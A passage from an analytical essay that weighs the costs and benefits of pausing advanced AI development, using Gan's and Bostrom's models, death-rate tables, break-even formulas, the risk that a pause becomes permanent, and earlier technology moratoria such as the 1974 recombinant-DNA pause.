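m · A > w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is all the danger still to come, and w is the danger from the current model during that month. Gan leaves out deaths from old age and disease, which Bostrom counts as the danger of waiting in his rule.

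At the start of the 18 months, m is 0.086 and A is 1.386, so a month of research is worth about 0.119. The danger of waiting is about 0.002, so waiting is better. Waiting stops being worthwhile after month 15.9, because by then the current model is dangerous and there is less future danger for new knowledge to prevent.

The figure of 0.086 means that a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Gan derived it from the AI Futures Project's guess that having outside assessors cap each company's risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. He treated this as equivalent to a one-year pause at the start and calculated how productive the research would have to be to cut the risk that much. Because he assumed that a year of waiting removes that much risk, his result can't be evidence for it.

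His formula can show what other guesses would imply. In this table the company pauses for a year at the start, and its computing power doesn't grow in the meantime:

| Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's figure | Chance of catastrophe after a one-year pause | Rate of safety progress | Break-even risk for people now alive, if safety kept improving at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 75.7% | none | 97% |
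| A quarter | 66.6% | 11% a year | 17% |
| Half | 57.2% | 24% a year | 8.2% |
| Gan's figure | 40% | 47% a year | 3.7% |
| Double | 17.1% | 77% a year | 1.6% |

If the research achieves nothing, the pause makes things slightly worse, because people spend an extra year exposed to the first model. By Gan's figure, even six weeks of research would remove about 11% of later danger. Grace warns against treating a temporary delay as worthless, and on these assumptions Anthropic's delay would have some value.

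### Pausing early or late

Gan also works out when to take a pause of a given length. He compares two possible start dates, t₁ and the later t₂, and assumes that development continues in the same way after either pause. The later pause leaves less total danger exactly when:

∫ from t₂ to T of λ(u) · [e^(−z₁(u)) − e^(−z₂(u))] du > ∫ from t₁ to t₂ of λ(u) · [1 − e^(−z₁(u))] du + E₂ − E₁

T is the end of the 18-month period, and λ(u) is the danger at time u if the company doesn't pause. z₁(u) and z₂(u) are the knowledge from the early and late pauses that is still useful at time u. E₁ and E₂ are the danger from the model in use during the early pause and the late pause.

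The left side is the extra protection the later pause provides after it begins. The first term on the right is the protection people give up between the two dates by not pausing earlier. E₂ − E₁ is the extra danger of pausing with a more capable model.

Gan tried a one-year pause in which the company moves the computing power it was using for capability research to safety research. This makes learning about twice as fast as usual. (Moving all its computing power to safety would be a 20-fold increase, but it would speed up learning only 2.7 times, because each extra chip helps less.)

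| Research productivity at the end of the period, relative to the start | Safety knowledge that stays useful over the period | Best month to start the pause | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | If it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

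In this scenario, waiting is worthwhile only when stronger models make research more productive and early lessons also lose much of their value. Even then, waiting until the best month lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about 3 percentage points. Most capability gains in the scenario come in the last few months, so a company that paused in month 9.2 would be less than a fifth of the way from the first model to the last, and would be stopping well before it got as close as possible to dangerous AI.

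If Belrose is right, though, a threefold rise in productivity may be far too small. If research on the early models teaches nothing useful, z₁ is zero and delaying the pause gives up no protection. The later pause is then better whenever its protection outweighs the added danger of waiting with a stronger model. Settling the question would require knowing how useful research on today's models will be for models several generations later, and nobody has measured that either.

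### Computing power that piles up

Belrose's other major objection is that chips would keep improving during a pause. She says their performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would be 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the better chips immediately, and AI might suddenly become much more capable. New training methods could also pile up if researchers kept inventing them but couldn't use them.

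Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals comes from sudden jumps in AI's abilities, because people would have little time to notice and fix a problem. If governments lifted the pause gradually, the jump would be smaller. But she expects countries that hadn't paused to catch up, which would pressure the others to lift it quickly.

Her figures make a long pause look much riskier than a short one. In one year, chips would become only about 1.3 times better for the same money. But companies also buy more chips, and Gan assumes that the company's computing power doubles every six months, or quadruples in a year. Computing power might grow more slowly during a pause, since companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use to train stronger models.

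In Gan's model, a pause can reduce the risk of catastrophe even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company has more computing power afterwards. During a one-year pause at the start, people face a little extra danger from the first model. The company then gets through the more dangerous stages faster, so people spend less time exposed to each model. Overall, the chance of catastrophe falls by almost 5 percentage points. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the extra danger during the wait is larger than the reduction in danger afterwards.

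This result assumes that moving to a stronger model is equally dangerous whether the company does it slowly or quickly. Belrose denies this. Gan acknowledges that if faster progress made each step more dangerous, catching up after a pause could add risk. The AI Futures Project, which favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, also warns that unused computing power could lead to a very fast acceleration when an international agreement ends.

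A government could prevent the catch-up by continuing to limit capability research after the pause. With four times the computing power, a company could follow its original schedule a year late using an eighth of that power instead of half. It could use the rest for safety research or for customers. But the government would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is hard and may be impossible if they are as closely connected as Belrose thinks.

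Slowing AI progress without stopping it reduces risk only if people learn enough during the slowdown. If safety research achieves nothing, the company spends longer with each dangerous model in use. In Gan's scenario, a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of computing power would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making the company use older AI models for its research would raise it by 16.8 percentage points.

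### A cap on danger or a cap on delay

A government that doesn't know how fast safety is progressing could either set the length of a slowdown and accept the remaining risk, or cap the risk and accept whatever delay that requires. The AI Futures Project has suggested a cap of 1% a month on the chance that each leading company causes an existential catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, a similar cap would delay AI by 12 months if safety research were as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it were half as productive, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

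Governments may want to promise both a cap on danger and a short delay, because the leading country has rivals. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. With the 18 months of normal development, that leaves 30 months for safety research. Without any such research, just having the final model in use would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If the company used all its computing power for safety and research were as productive as Gan assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them together 17.2 months. If research were less than 0.57 times that productive, the halvings would take more than 30 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

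Gan found a plan that works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as he assumes. The company spends the first year entirely on that research, then develops AI on its original schedule and puts all the computing power it doesn't need for development into safety. If the research is exactly 0.69 times as productive, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Gan doesn't know whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

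Waiting for better research conditions is also harder under a cap, because a pause can't undo danger that people have already faced. Gan tried a cap about three times looser, in the case where later research is three times as productive and half of early knowledge loses its value. The company could keep both promises with a one-year pause only if the pause began between months 13.5 and 15.8. Before then, it wouldn't have learned enough that would still be useful at the end, and after then, the danger would already have exceeded the cap.

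For this kind of promise, a government only needs evidence that the productivity of safety research is above some minimum, not an exact figure. In Gan's scenario, the cheapest version of his plan would need 7.5 months of learning at the start instead of a full year if the government could be sure that research was as productive as he assumes, rather than only 0.69 times as productive.

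## What a year of waiting costs

By Bostrom's count, about 62 million people, or 0.75% of those now alive, would die during a one-year wait. But in his timing model 2.5% die each year, more than three times as many, so the model overstates the harm of a short wait.

The 2.5% comes from his assumption that the average person has 40 more years to live. If everyone had a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, people would live 40 more years on average, but a child would be as likely to die next year as a ninety-year-old. In reality, most people alive today are fairly young, and most of their deaths are decades away.

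| Length of the wait | Share of today's people who die, at a constant 2.5% a year | Share who die if the rate starts at 0.75% and rises with age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 5 years | 12% | 4% |
| 10 years | 22% | 9% |
| 20 years | 39% | 20% |
| 40 years | 63% | 50% |

(The last column assumes that the death rate rises by a little under 4% a year as today's people get older, which also gives them 40 more years on average.)

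The 40 years are the right number for deciding whether to build superintelligence at all, because they measure how long people would live if it never came. Whether to wait one more year depends instead on how many people will die in that year.

### The break-even risk at the real death rate

If safety improves by 10% a year, using 0.75% instead of 2.5% in Bostrom's formula lowers the break-even risk from 18.6% to about 6%. The figures below are calculated from his formula and do not appear in his paper. The waits also assume that safety improves by 10% a year.

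| Launch risk today | Percentage points a year must remove, at 2.5% | Percentage points a year must remove, at 0.75% | Best wait, at 2.5% | Best wait, at 0.75% and rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 | 0.64 | none | none |
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.60 | none | 3.5 years |
| 20% | 1.9 | 0.53 | 8 months | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.30 | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 80% | 0.4 | 0.08 | 13.8 years | 18 years |

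Using the real death rate instead of Bostrom's makes the biggest difference for people who think the risk is between 10% and 20%. With Bostrom's rate they should launch now or within months, and with the real one they should wait for years. One commenter on Bostrom's paper calculated that at a 20% risk, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations would wait 11 years. At the real death rate, an 11-year wait would instead raise the average person's life expectancy from 1,120 years to nearly 1,200.

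Nobody seems to have raised this point with Bostrom. The commenter who recalculated his table kept the 2.5%. But elsewhere, people on both sides of the pause debate use a death rate of about 0.7% as the threshold that a one-year pause has to meet.

The higher number has some support, because the reworked figures count only years of life and leave out every catastrophe except a failed launch. Bostrom told a commenter that a big nuclear war, a bad engineered pandemic or a global breakdown of order would be devastating for people now alive, even if humanity eventually recovered. He is right, but raising the rate to 2.5% would take something like a 1 in 20 chance each year of an event that killed a third of humanity. Adding a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, roughly what Ord's estimates imply, raises the break-even risk only from 6% to 7%.

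Impatience makes more difference. If people discount the future at 3% a year and expect life after the launch to be twice as good, the break-even risk is about 15% at the real death rate, compared with 25% at Bostrom's. With discounting, the survivors also lose by waiting, because they would rather the better life began sooner.

The reworked figures are also based on the assumption that every survivor gains equally. Most of the people who die during a wait are old, and in the model an eighty-five-year-old who dies a month before the launch loses the same 1,400 years as a child. If early treatments slowed ageing but couldn't reverse it, old people would lose much less by dying before the launch, and the loss from a year of waiting would be less than 0.75%.

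### One percentage point a year

In online debates about a pause, some people use the rule of thumb that a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. They reason that nearly 1% of the people alive would die because of the delay.

If only deaths count, the rule is too strict at every level of risk. The real death rate is below 1%, and some of the people who die waiting would have died in a failed launch anyway. At a launch risk of 50%, half of them would have, so a year of waiting has to remove only about 0.3 percentage points of risk. Impatient people who expect a much better life might still want a year to remove more than one point. On the assumptions that gave a break-even risk of 15%, a year would have to remove 1.8 points from a launch risk of 10%.

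Critics object that a society that consistently followed the rule would probably destroy itself. If people accepted a 1% chance of extinction every year in return for faster progress, the chance of extinction within a century would be about 63%. Defenders reply that superintelligence is a single gamble, because few other choices involve risking human survival to lengthen everyone's life, and after a successful launch there would be little to gain from taking such a risk again.

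This seems right, but the single gamble could be very large. Suppose the launch risk is 60% and falls by 0.9 points a year. Under the one-point rule, people would launch immediately. Under a rule that used the real death rate, they would wait about 21 years and still launch at a risk of about 41%, because by then today's people would be dying at more than twice the present rate. Someone who cares only about people alive today may accept this, but it is a terrible plan for anyone who cares whether humanity survives.

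Many people fall between these two positions. Some would accept about 0.1 points of added risk to avoid a year of delay, because they think most people care more about their children having a future than about defeating old age. Others think governments would accept only about 0.01 points. Others note that societies spend heavily on health care and very little on preventing extinction, which suggests a figure closer to 1. This spending is weak evidence, since it mostly goes to treatments that already exist.

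*guys i might be an e acc*, a LessWrong post, estimates how many deaths a ten-year AI pause would cause and prevent. Its title refers to effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress. The writer had broadly agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, then made the estimate with different guesses: 60 million deaths a year, 40 years until AGI, and a pause that would halve the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. On these guesses, the pause would lead to 600 million deaths and prevent 400 million on average, a net increase of 200 million. The writer opposed a pause, though not confidently.

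With these numbers, a ten-year pause has to lower the risk by 7.5 percentage points to break even. If the risk starts at 10%, halving it removes only 5 points, so the pause falls short. If it starts at 20%, halving it removes 10 points, and the pause saves a net 200 million lives. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the initial guess about the risk.

One reader raised the case of a pause that only postpones certain extinction by ten years. In the sum, this pause adds 600 million deaths and has no benefit, even though it gives eight billion people ten more years each. Counting years of life instead of deaths fixes this. The change makes little difference when the survivors of a launch can expect to live 1,400 years, but a large one when a launch would probably fail or would add only a few years.

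### Failing to save and killing

These calculations all treat a death during the wait as being as bad as a death caused by the launch. In the discussion under Bostrom's paper, one commenter argued that a government that stops companies from developing cures harms the sick, much as a person holding a gun to a surgeon's head harms the patient. Another replied that a cancer patient can sue the factory whose pollution caused the cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before he would have found the cure. On that view, people who slow AI down are withholding a benefit, whereas people who launch a lethal system are killing.

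A government-enforced pause is more like the gun than the retirement, but the launch is more like the factory, and most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. If each death in a failed launch counted twice as much as a death during the wait, the break-even risk would fall from about 6% to about 3%.

### How many deaths earlier AI would prevent

In Bostrom's model, everyone's chance of dying falls on the day of the launch to that of a healthy person in their early twenties. Real treatments would take longer, perhaps the five to ten years that Amodei expects for curing most major diseases.

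This delay between launch and treatments hardly weakens the case for hurrying if its length is fixed. If treatments arrive ten years after launch, launching in 2031 instead of 2030 moves them from 2040 to 2041, so the harm from waiting a year is the deaths in 2040. A ten-year delay lowers the break-even risk in Bostrom's own model only from 18.6% to 18.5%. At the real death rate, waiting a year leads to slightly more deaths with the delay than without it, because people alive today will be ten years older and about 1% of them will die in that year.

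The lag between launch and new treatments affects whose lives an earlier launch could save. If treatments take ten years, even an immediate launch would come too late for someone with six months to live, and a failed launch could take those months from them. Launching sooner would help people who will be close to death ten years from now, many of whom feel fine today.

Fewer people would die because of a year's wait if some of the work continued during it. Governments could use a pause to speed up drug trials, and biologists would keep learning about ageing. If each year of waiting shortened the later lag by three months, a one-year wait would delay treatments by nine months and lead to about 46 million deaths instead of 62 million.

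Ordinary medicine could also cut the death rate. If the rate fell from 0.75% to 0.5%, the break-even risk would fall from about 6% to about 4%. Bostrom agreed with a commenter that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the optimal wait before launch. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, though it has been slow so far. Another commenter complained that Bostrom admits in his paper that a breakthrough in life extension could push the launch back considerably, yet never estimates how likely one is. Bostrom didn't give a number in his replies either. This is a real gap, since he models safety progress in great detail and the death rate matters just as much to the result.

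Several commenters raised cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. If it worked and most people used it, people who died during a wait could still benefit from AI. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that the technology already preserves people well enough, but almost nobody signs up, and he thinks the social obstacles are very hard to overcome.

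A pause in building stronger AI would leave existing AI in use. Doctors and drug researchers could keep working with the models of 2026 and would probably find new uses for them, so the pause would postpone only the benefits that stronger systems could add.

Bostrom lists longer exposure to the dangers of existing AI systems among the ways a pause could do harm. In Gan's scenario, the first model alone has about a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, or 2 to 3% a year. If that were right, the AI already in use would do more harm during a year of waiting than old age and disease. But his scenario is much more pessimistic than most.

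### Getting rich a year later

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. Suppose it would raise economic growth from 2% a year to 10%, the rates Jones used. A one-year delay would replace a year of 10% growth with a year of 2% growth, leaving people about 7% poorer in every later year than they would otherwise have been. They would reach any given standard of living about ten months later.

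If AI's faster growth never came, people would be 53% poorer after ten years, 90% poorer after thirty and 98% poorer after fifty. The loss from a one-year delay would stay at 7%.

Existing AI would reduce this loss if it raised growth during the pause. If the economy grew by 4% in the year of waiting, people would be about 5% poorer afterwards. But Bostrom worries that a pause could cause a recession. If the economy shrank by 2% that year, they would be about 11% poorer.

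Economists weigh lost income against the risk of death by looking at what people will pay for safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's economic output per head. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

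In Jones's model, a planner with nearly log utility would accept a 35% risk of extinction to get 10% growth rather than never have it. Under the same assumptions, getting that growth a year sooner is worth a risk of only about 0.7 percentage points. For a planner with a γ of 2, whose wellbeing has an upper limit, the figures are 4.9% and about 0.2 points.

A year of missed growth matters about as much as a year of deaths if people go on valuing extra money as they get richer, and much less if they don't. But Jones's numbers are for people with American incomes. A year's delay would hurt someone living on a few dollars a day far more.

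### The old, the young and the worst off

The average death rate of 0.75% combines people in very different positions. Bostrom's formula gives each person a different break-even risk, depending on their own chance of dying in the next year. These figures again assume safety progress of 10% a year:

| Chance of dying in the next year | Roughly who this is, in a rich country | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
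| 0.07% | A healthy person in their early twenties | 0% |
| 0.25% | An American in their thirties | 1.7% |
| 1% | A sixty-year-old | 8% |
| 5% | An eighty-year-old | 32% |
| 50% | Someone with a very serious illness | 87% |

A healthy twenty-two-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. Waiting another year costs them nothing that superintelligence could have prevented, so if they cared only about their own lifespan they would wait as long as the risk was still falling. (They would change their minds as they got older.)

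The world's median age is a little over 30, so at these death rates most people would want the launch risk to be no more than a few percent. The average break-even risk is higher, about 6%, because a minority of old and ill people have by far the most to lose from a delay. Death rates at a given age are higher in poor countries, which would narrow the gap somewhat.

Waiting can be the better choice even for people in late middle age. Suppose a 55-year-old can launch superintelligence today at a 50% risk or in 70 years at a 1% risk. If those are the only options, launching today is better for them, because they won't live to 125. But if they can launch at any time and the risk falls by the same proportion each year, it will be about 29% after ten years. Around nine in ten 55-year-olds live to 65, so waiting ten years gives them about a 64% chance of reaching the long life that superintelligence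 could bring, compared with 50% if they launch today.

People may not want the launch dates that come out best in these calculations. Haggstrom, who is 58 and should gain from a fairly early launch, calls speeding up AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". Bostrom lists reasons old people might prefer to wait, such as love for a grandchild, and reasons others might hurry, including profit and glory.

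Bostrom also considers what would follow if society gave extra weight to people who are worse off, as prioritarianism recommends. Public policy often does this, for example by counting a gain to a poor person as more important than an equal gain to a rich one. The old, the sick and the poor have the most reason to want an early launch, so giving them priority would make the best launch date earlier. If the people who would die in the next year counted twice as much as everyone else, the break-even risk would rise from about 6% to about 12%.

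Bostrom argues that the world's poor are not better able to wait, even though poor countries have young populations. He notes that life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The younger populations narrow this gap in remaining years but don't close it, so the poor can still expect to die sooner on average.

Old people are less obviously worse off than young ones, since they have already had long lives. Bostrom imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at 30 from a genetic condition, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has a stronger claim to the drug just for having lived less so far. He prefers to compare people's total lifespans, or the years they have left.

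If the worst off are those with the shortest expected total lifespan, then in rich countries they are people of around 80. Younger people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress, and people of 100 have already lived longer than most newborns will. This again gives older people some priority, though Bostrom is unsure how the comparison turns out in poor countries, where many children die very young.

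These comparisons measure how badly off people would be without superintelligence. Another version of prioritarianism gives priority to those who actually end up worst off. The worst off may be a five-year-old who dies in a failed launch, having lived far less than anyone who dies of old age during a pause. This version gives extra weight to deaths in a failed launch too, so it could favour waiting. Bostrom pointed out to a commenter on his paper that some egalitarians care about how people's lives turn out, not only about their chances.

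## Whether a delay stays a delay

If a pause never ended, people would lose the whole benefit of superintelligence. So the more likely a pause is to become permanent, the more it has to reduce the risk of the launch to be worthwhile.

Suppose a pause would cut the launch risk from p to q, but has a probability s of becoming permanent. A launch today succeeds with probability 1 − p. If people pause, they get a successful launch only if the pause ends and the later launch works, which has a probability of (1 − s)(1 − q). Leaving aside deaths during the wait and everything else, pausing is better if:

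(1 − s)(1 − q) > 1 − p

This is the same as:

p − q > s(1 − p) / (1 − s)

When s is small, a pause has to cut the launch risk by roughly s times the chance that a launch now would go well, because dividing by 1 − s makes little difference. If the launch risk is 20%, a launch now has an 80% chance of going well, so a pause with a 1% chance of becoming permanent has to remove about 0.8 percentage points of risk. A pause with a 10% chance of becoming permanent has to remove about 8 points, or 8.9 by the exact formula.

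| Launch risk today | Points a pause must remove if it has a 1% chance of becoming permanent | 10% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.96 | impossible | impossible |
| 20% | 0.81 | 8.9 | impossible |
| 50% | 0.51 | 5.6 | 16.7 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.56 | 1.7 |

In the "impossible" cells, the pause would have to remove more risk than there is. If a pause is more likely to become permanent than a launch today is to kill everyone, the pause isn't worthwhile even if it would make the launch perfectly safe. A permanent pause would be a much smaller loss for people who think the launch risk is 95%, since they would give up only a 5% chance of success.

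The formula assigns no value to a world without superintelligence, which is a good enough approximation when a successful launch would give people 1,400 years of life. If a successful launch gave them only 60 years, a permanent ban would still leave them 40 years. A pause with a 10% chance of becoming permanent would then have to lower a 20% risk by only about 1.5 percentage points to be worthwhile.

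A 1% chance that a pause becomes permanent lowers the average person's life expectancy by about 11 years (1% of 80% of 1,400). The deaths during a one-year pause lower it by about 8 years. If the launch risk is 20%, safety improves by 10% a year, and people die at the real rate, a one-year pause stops being worthwhile for people now alive once its chance of becoming permanent reaches a little under 2%. The best pause under these assumptions is 8.4 years, which stops being worthwhile if the chance of permanence is above about 7%.

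Whether a pause is effectively permanent depends on whether we count only people now alive or future generations too. For people now alive, a pause of 80 years is nearly as bad as one that lasts forever. Suppose that once a pause has outlived its purpose, there is a 2% chance each year that people end it. The pause then has a 45% chance of lasting another 40 years, a 13% chance of lasting another century and a 0.004% chance of lasting another 500 years. For future generations, it is almost certainly only a delay. But they would lose far more from a permanent pause than from any ordinary delay, so on an impersonal view the chance of permanence is nearly the whole case against pausing.

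### How a pause could become permanent

Bostrom thinks a brief moratorium could become a ban, or that people could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. He doesn't estimate how likely either is.

People could keep extending a delay even if everyone wanted superintelligence eventually. Bostrom's example is someone who has resolved to swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. A fixed discount rate could explain the hesitation only if it were about 50% a minute. People who hesitate like this when danger is imminent might reach the launch date, think "not today", set a new date and do the same again.

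The launch could also be put off repeatedly if the people in charge always came from a group that gains by waiting. With safety improving by 10% a year, an American in their thirties who cared only about their own lifespan would launch at a risk of about 1.7%. A risk of 20% would take about 23 years to fall that far. By then, this person would be in their fifties or sixties and would accept a higher risk, but if new people in their thirties had taken over, they would still wait for 1.7%. If healthy people in their early twenties always decided, they would put off the launch for as long as the risk kept falling.

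Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent endless postponement in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide freedom to choose the date.

Stigma could also make a pause last too long. Bostrom thinks this is more likely if a broad political movement against AI forces the pause on officials and makes the idea of superintelligence disreputable than if officials pause for technical reasons. This is a problem for supporters of a long pause, because a movement strong enough to stop a trillion-dollar industry may also be strong enough to prevent it from restarting.

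Global enforcement could also make a pause permanent. If every country enforced a ban strictly, no country could restart AI development and prompt the others to follow. Bostrom warns that the enforcers might gain enough power to push the world towards totalitarianism, and a totalitarian government could keep the ban for its own reasons.

But enforcement would probably get harder over time. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a theoretical paper, treats research as irreversible because people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause holds until ordinary consumer hardware can run superintelligence, after which nobody can control it. Such a ban would be temporary, but its end would be about as bad as possible.

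Finally, civilisation might collapse before the launch. Bostrom doesn't list this as a way for a pause to become permanent, but elsewhere he has tentatively cited the risk of never producing superintelligence as a reason for speed. A commenter on his forum post doubted that this risk was large, because survivors would probably rebuild and totalitarian regimes would probably fall before very long, but wasn't confident of either assumption. Even if both are right, only future generations would benefit, since rebuilding would take longer than anyone now alive has left. The break-even formula for humanity's survival already includes the danger of a collapse that nobody recovers from, so adding it to s would count it twice.

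### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom compares three ways of pausing:

| Who pauses | What ends the pause | Risk of permanence, in Bostrom's view | Other problems he expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer uses up its lead | A competitor catches up | Lowest | The lead may be only a few months |
| A government imposes a moratorium | The government lifts it | Higher, especially after a political campaign against AI | Bureaucracy, and AI work moving to the military |
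| Countries agree on a ban | The countries agree to end it | Highest, if they enforce it tightly | Cheating, conflict over accusations of cheating, and a powerful enforcement body |

Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 was a pause of the first kind. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and he limits the delay to the year the rival would need to catch up. A pause like this is very unlikely to become permanent, but it is also short. At a 50% launch risk, with 10% progress and the real death rate, the best wait for people now alive is 15 years, which is longer than any developer's lead.

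A longer pause needs government action, and the measures that make it harder to evade also make it harder to end. If one country pauses alone, developers elsewhere can carry on, perhaps less carefully. A pause in all countries with strict inspections would prevent this, but every major government might then have to agree before anyone could restart.

Bostrom thinks a more limited agreement might avoid some of these problems. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close, the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed time, and inspectors could check that the biggest data centres were idle. Governments could also allow development only when it meets safety standards. He thinks this might be better than a ban in theory, but he doubts that anyone could write the standards precisely enough, and if nobody could meet them, the rule would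 amount to a ban.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date. According to Bostrom, they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help the world through an eventual transition to superintelligence. These geniuses would first have to be born and grow up, so the wait would last at least decades. For older people alive today, this would be much the same as a permanent ban.

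Their proposal makes sense if they are right about the danger. At a launch risk of 99%, even a treaty with a 50% chance of becoming permanent would need to lower the risk by only one percentage point to be justified. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% could not justify that treaty this way, however safe it made the eventual launch, and would need to argue that it was very unlikely to become permanent or that humanity could have a good future without superintelligence.

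### Keeping the choice open

The strongest reason to accept some chance that a pause becomes permanent is that nobody can undo extinction. People can usually end a pause, so if they pause this year, they can still launch AI next year.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, examines how quickly to adopt a technology when some of its harms may be irreversible. In its model, every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a 20% chance of eventually causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. If the disaster happens, each sector using the technology suffers damage worth one to five times its output, and half of those sectors can't switch back.

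The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it can be that none is coming. With these numbers, the probability falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch once:

G > μ · λ · η · D

G is the extra output from using the new technology now, μ is the probability that a disaster is still to come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and D is the total loss if it can't. At the start, the chance of a disaster after which the sector can't switch back is μ·λ·η, or 0.5% a year (20% × 5% × 50%). D can be so large that even this small probability is a reason to wait.

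In their example, if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption should take almost 60. By the same condition, the first sectors should switch after about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one. A faster-improving technology should therefore start spreading sooner but take longer to reach the most dangerous sectors.

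Faster improvement justifies a longer wait because a more capable technology also does more damage. It also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them. On an impersonal view, a longer future justifies a longer wait for the same reason. When the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt it sooner.

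The model is only a partial guide to superintelligence. Disasters in the model reduce output, and society survives to learn from them. The model also assumes that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, a simplification that favours waiting. Every sector eventually switches to the technology, so a delay can't become permanent. The model supports going slowly when people are learning and know that they will act on what they learn.

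In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans reached a different result for the case where people discover harms by using AI. Faster adoption is then generally better, because people can notice problems and respond to them sooner. The case for speed is stronger when they can stop using AI afterwards. This is a good argument for using today's models widely, but a much weaker one for launching a system that might kill everyone, since nobody could respond if it did.

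People probably learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, modelled a company that learns in both ways and cares less than society does about possible harms. They found that a regulator should cap how far the company can scale the technology by each date, and use new evidence to set later caps. This gives the best guaranteed result even if the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. Among rules with that guarantee, it is the only one that regulators would have no reason to replace later.

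That helps prevent endless extension, because the limit depends on evidence and regulators don't have to keep an old promise that no longer makes sense. But the regulators in the model want what is best for society and aren't influenced by stigma or bureaucratic habit.

The value of keeping the choice open also depends on what people would do with it. Suppose the launch risk is equally likely to be 5% or 95%, and a year's pause would reveal which, without making the launch any safer. Someone who counts only years of life for people now alive gains nothing by finding out, because they would launch either way. Even at a 95% risk, a launch gives 70 expected years, compared with 40 without one. If people could use a longer pause to make the dangerous system safer, finding out would matter a great deal.

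For someone who cares about humanity's future, the information can be valuable by itself. Suppose humanity's future without superintelligence would be half as good as its future with it. Launching now is worth 50% of the best outcome on average, while waiting a year and launching only if the risk turns out to be 5% is worth 72.5%. The pause would be worthwhile even if it had a high chance of becoming permanent, because a permanent ban would be no worse on average than launching now.

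Bostrom points out that if people pause too early and decide the pause was pointless, they may refuse to pause later, when it would do more good.

### What happened to earlier pauses

Governments and scientists have stopped other technologies before, for very different lengths of time:

| What people stopped | When it began | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms | July 1974 | Most resumed under safety rules agreed in February 1975 |
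| US federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, which can make viruses more dangerous | October 2014 | Funding resumed under a new review process in December 2017 |
| Approvals to build new nuclear reactors in the US | After 1978 | Approvals resumed in February 2012 |
| Cloning to produce human babies | After 1997, through bans in many countries | The bans remain |

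The recombinant-DNA pause is the best precedent for a short technical pause. In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues to hold off on experiments they feared might create dangerous microbes. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on precautions, including using bacteria that couldn't easily survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

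This pause looks something like a delay by a few leading AI developers, because the people doing the work called for it and wanted to resume. But much less money was at stake, and within months the scientists had a practical way to contain the danger. AI researchers might not find one so quickly. A shared wish to resume makes a permanent ban less likely, but it also makes people more likely to resume before the problem is solved.

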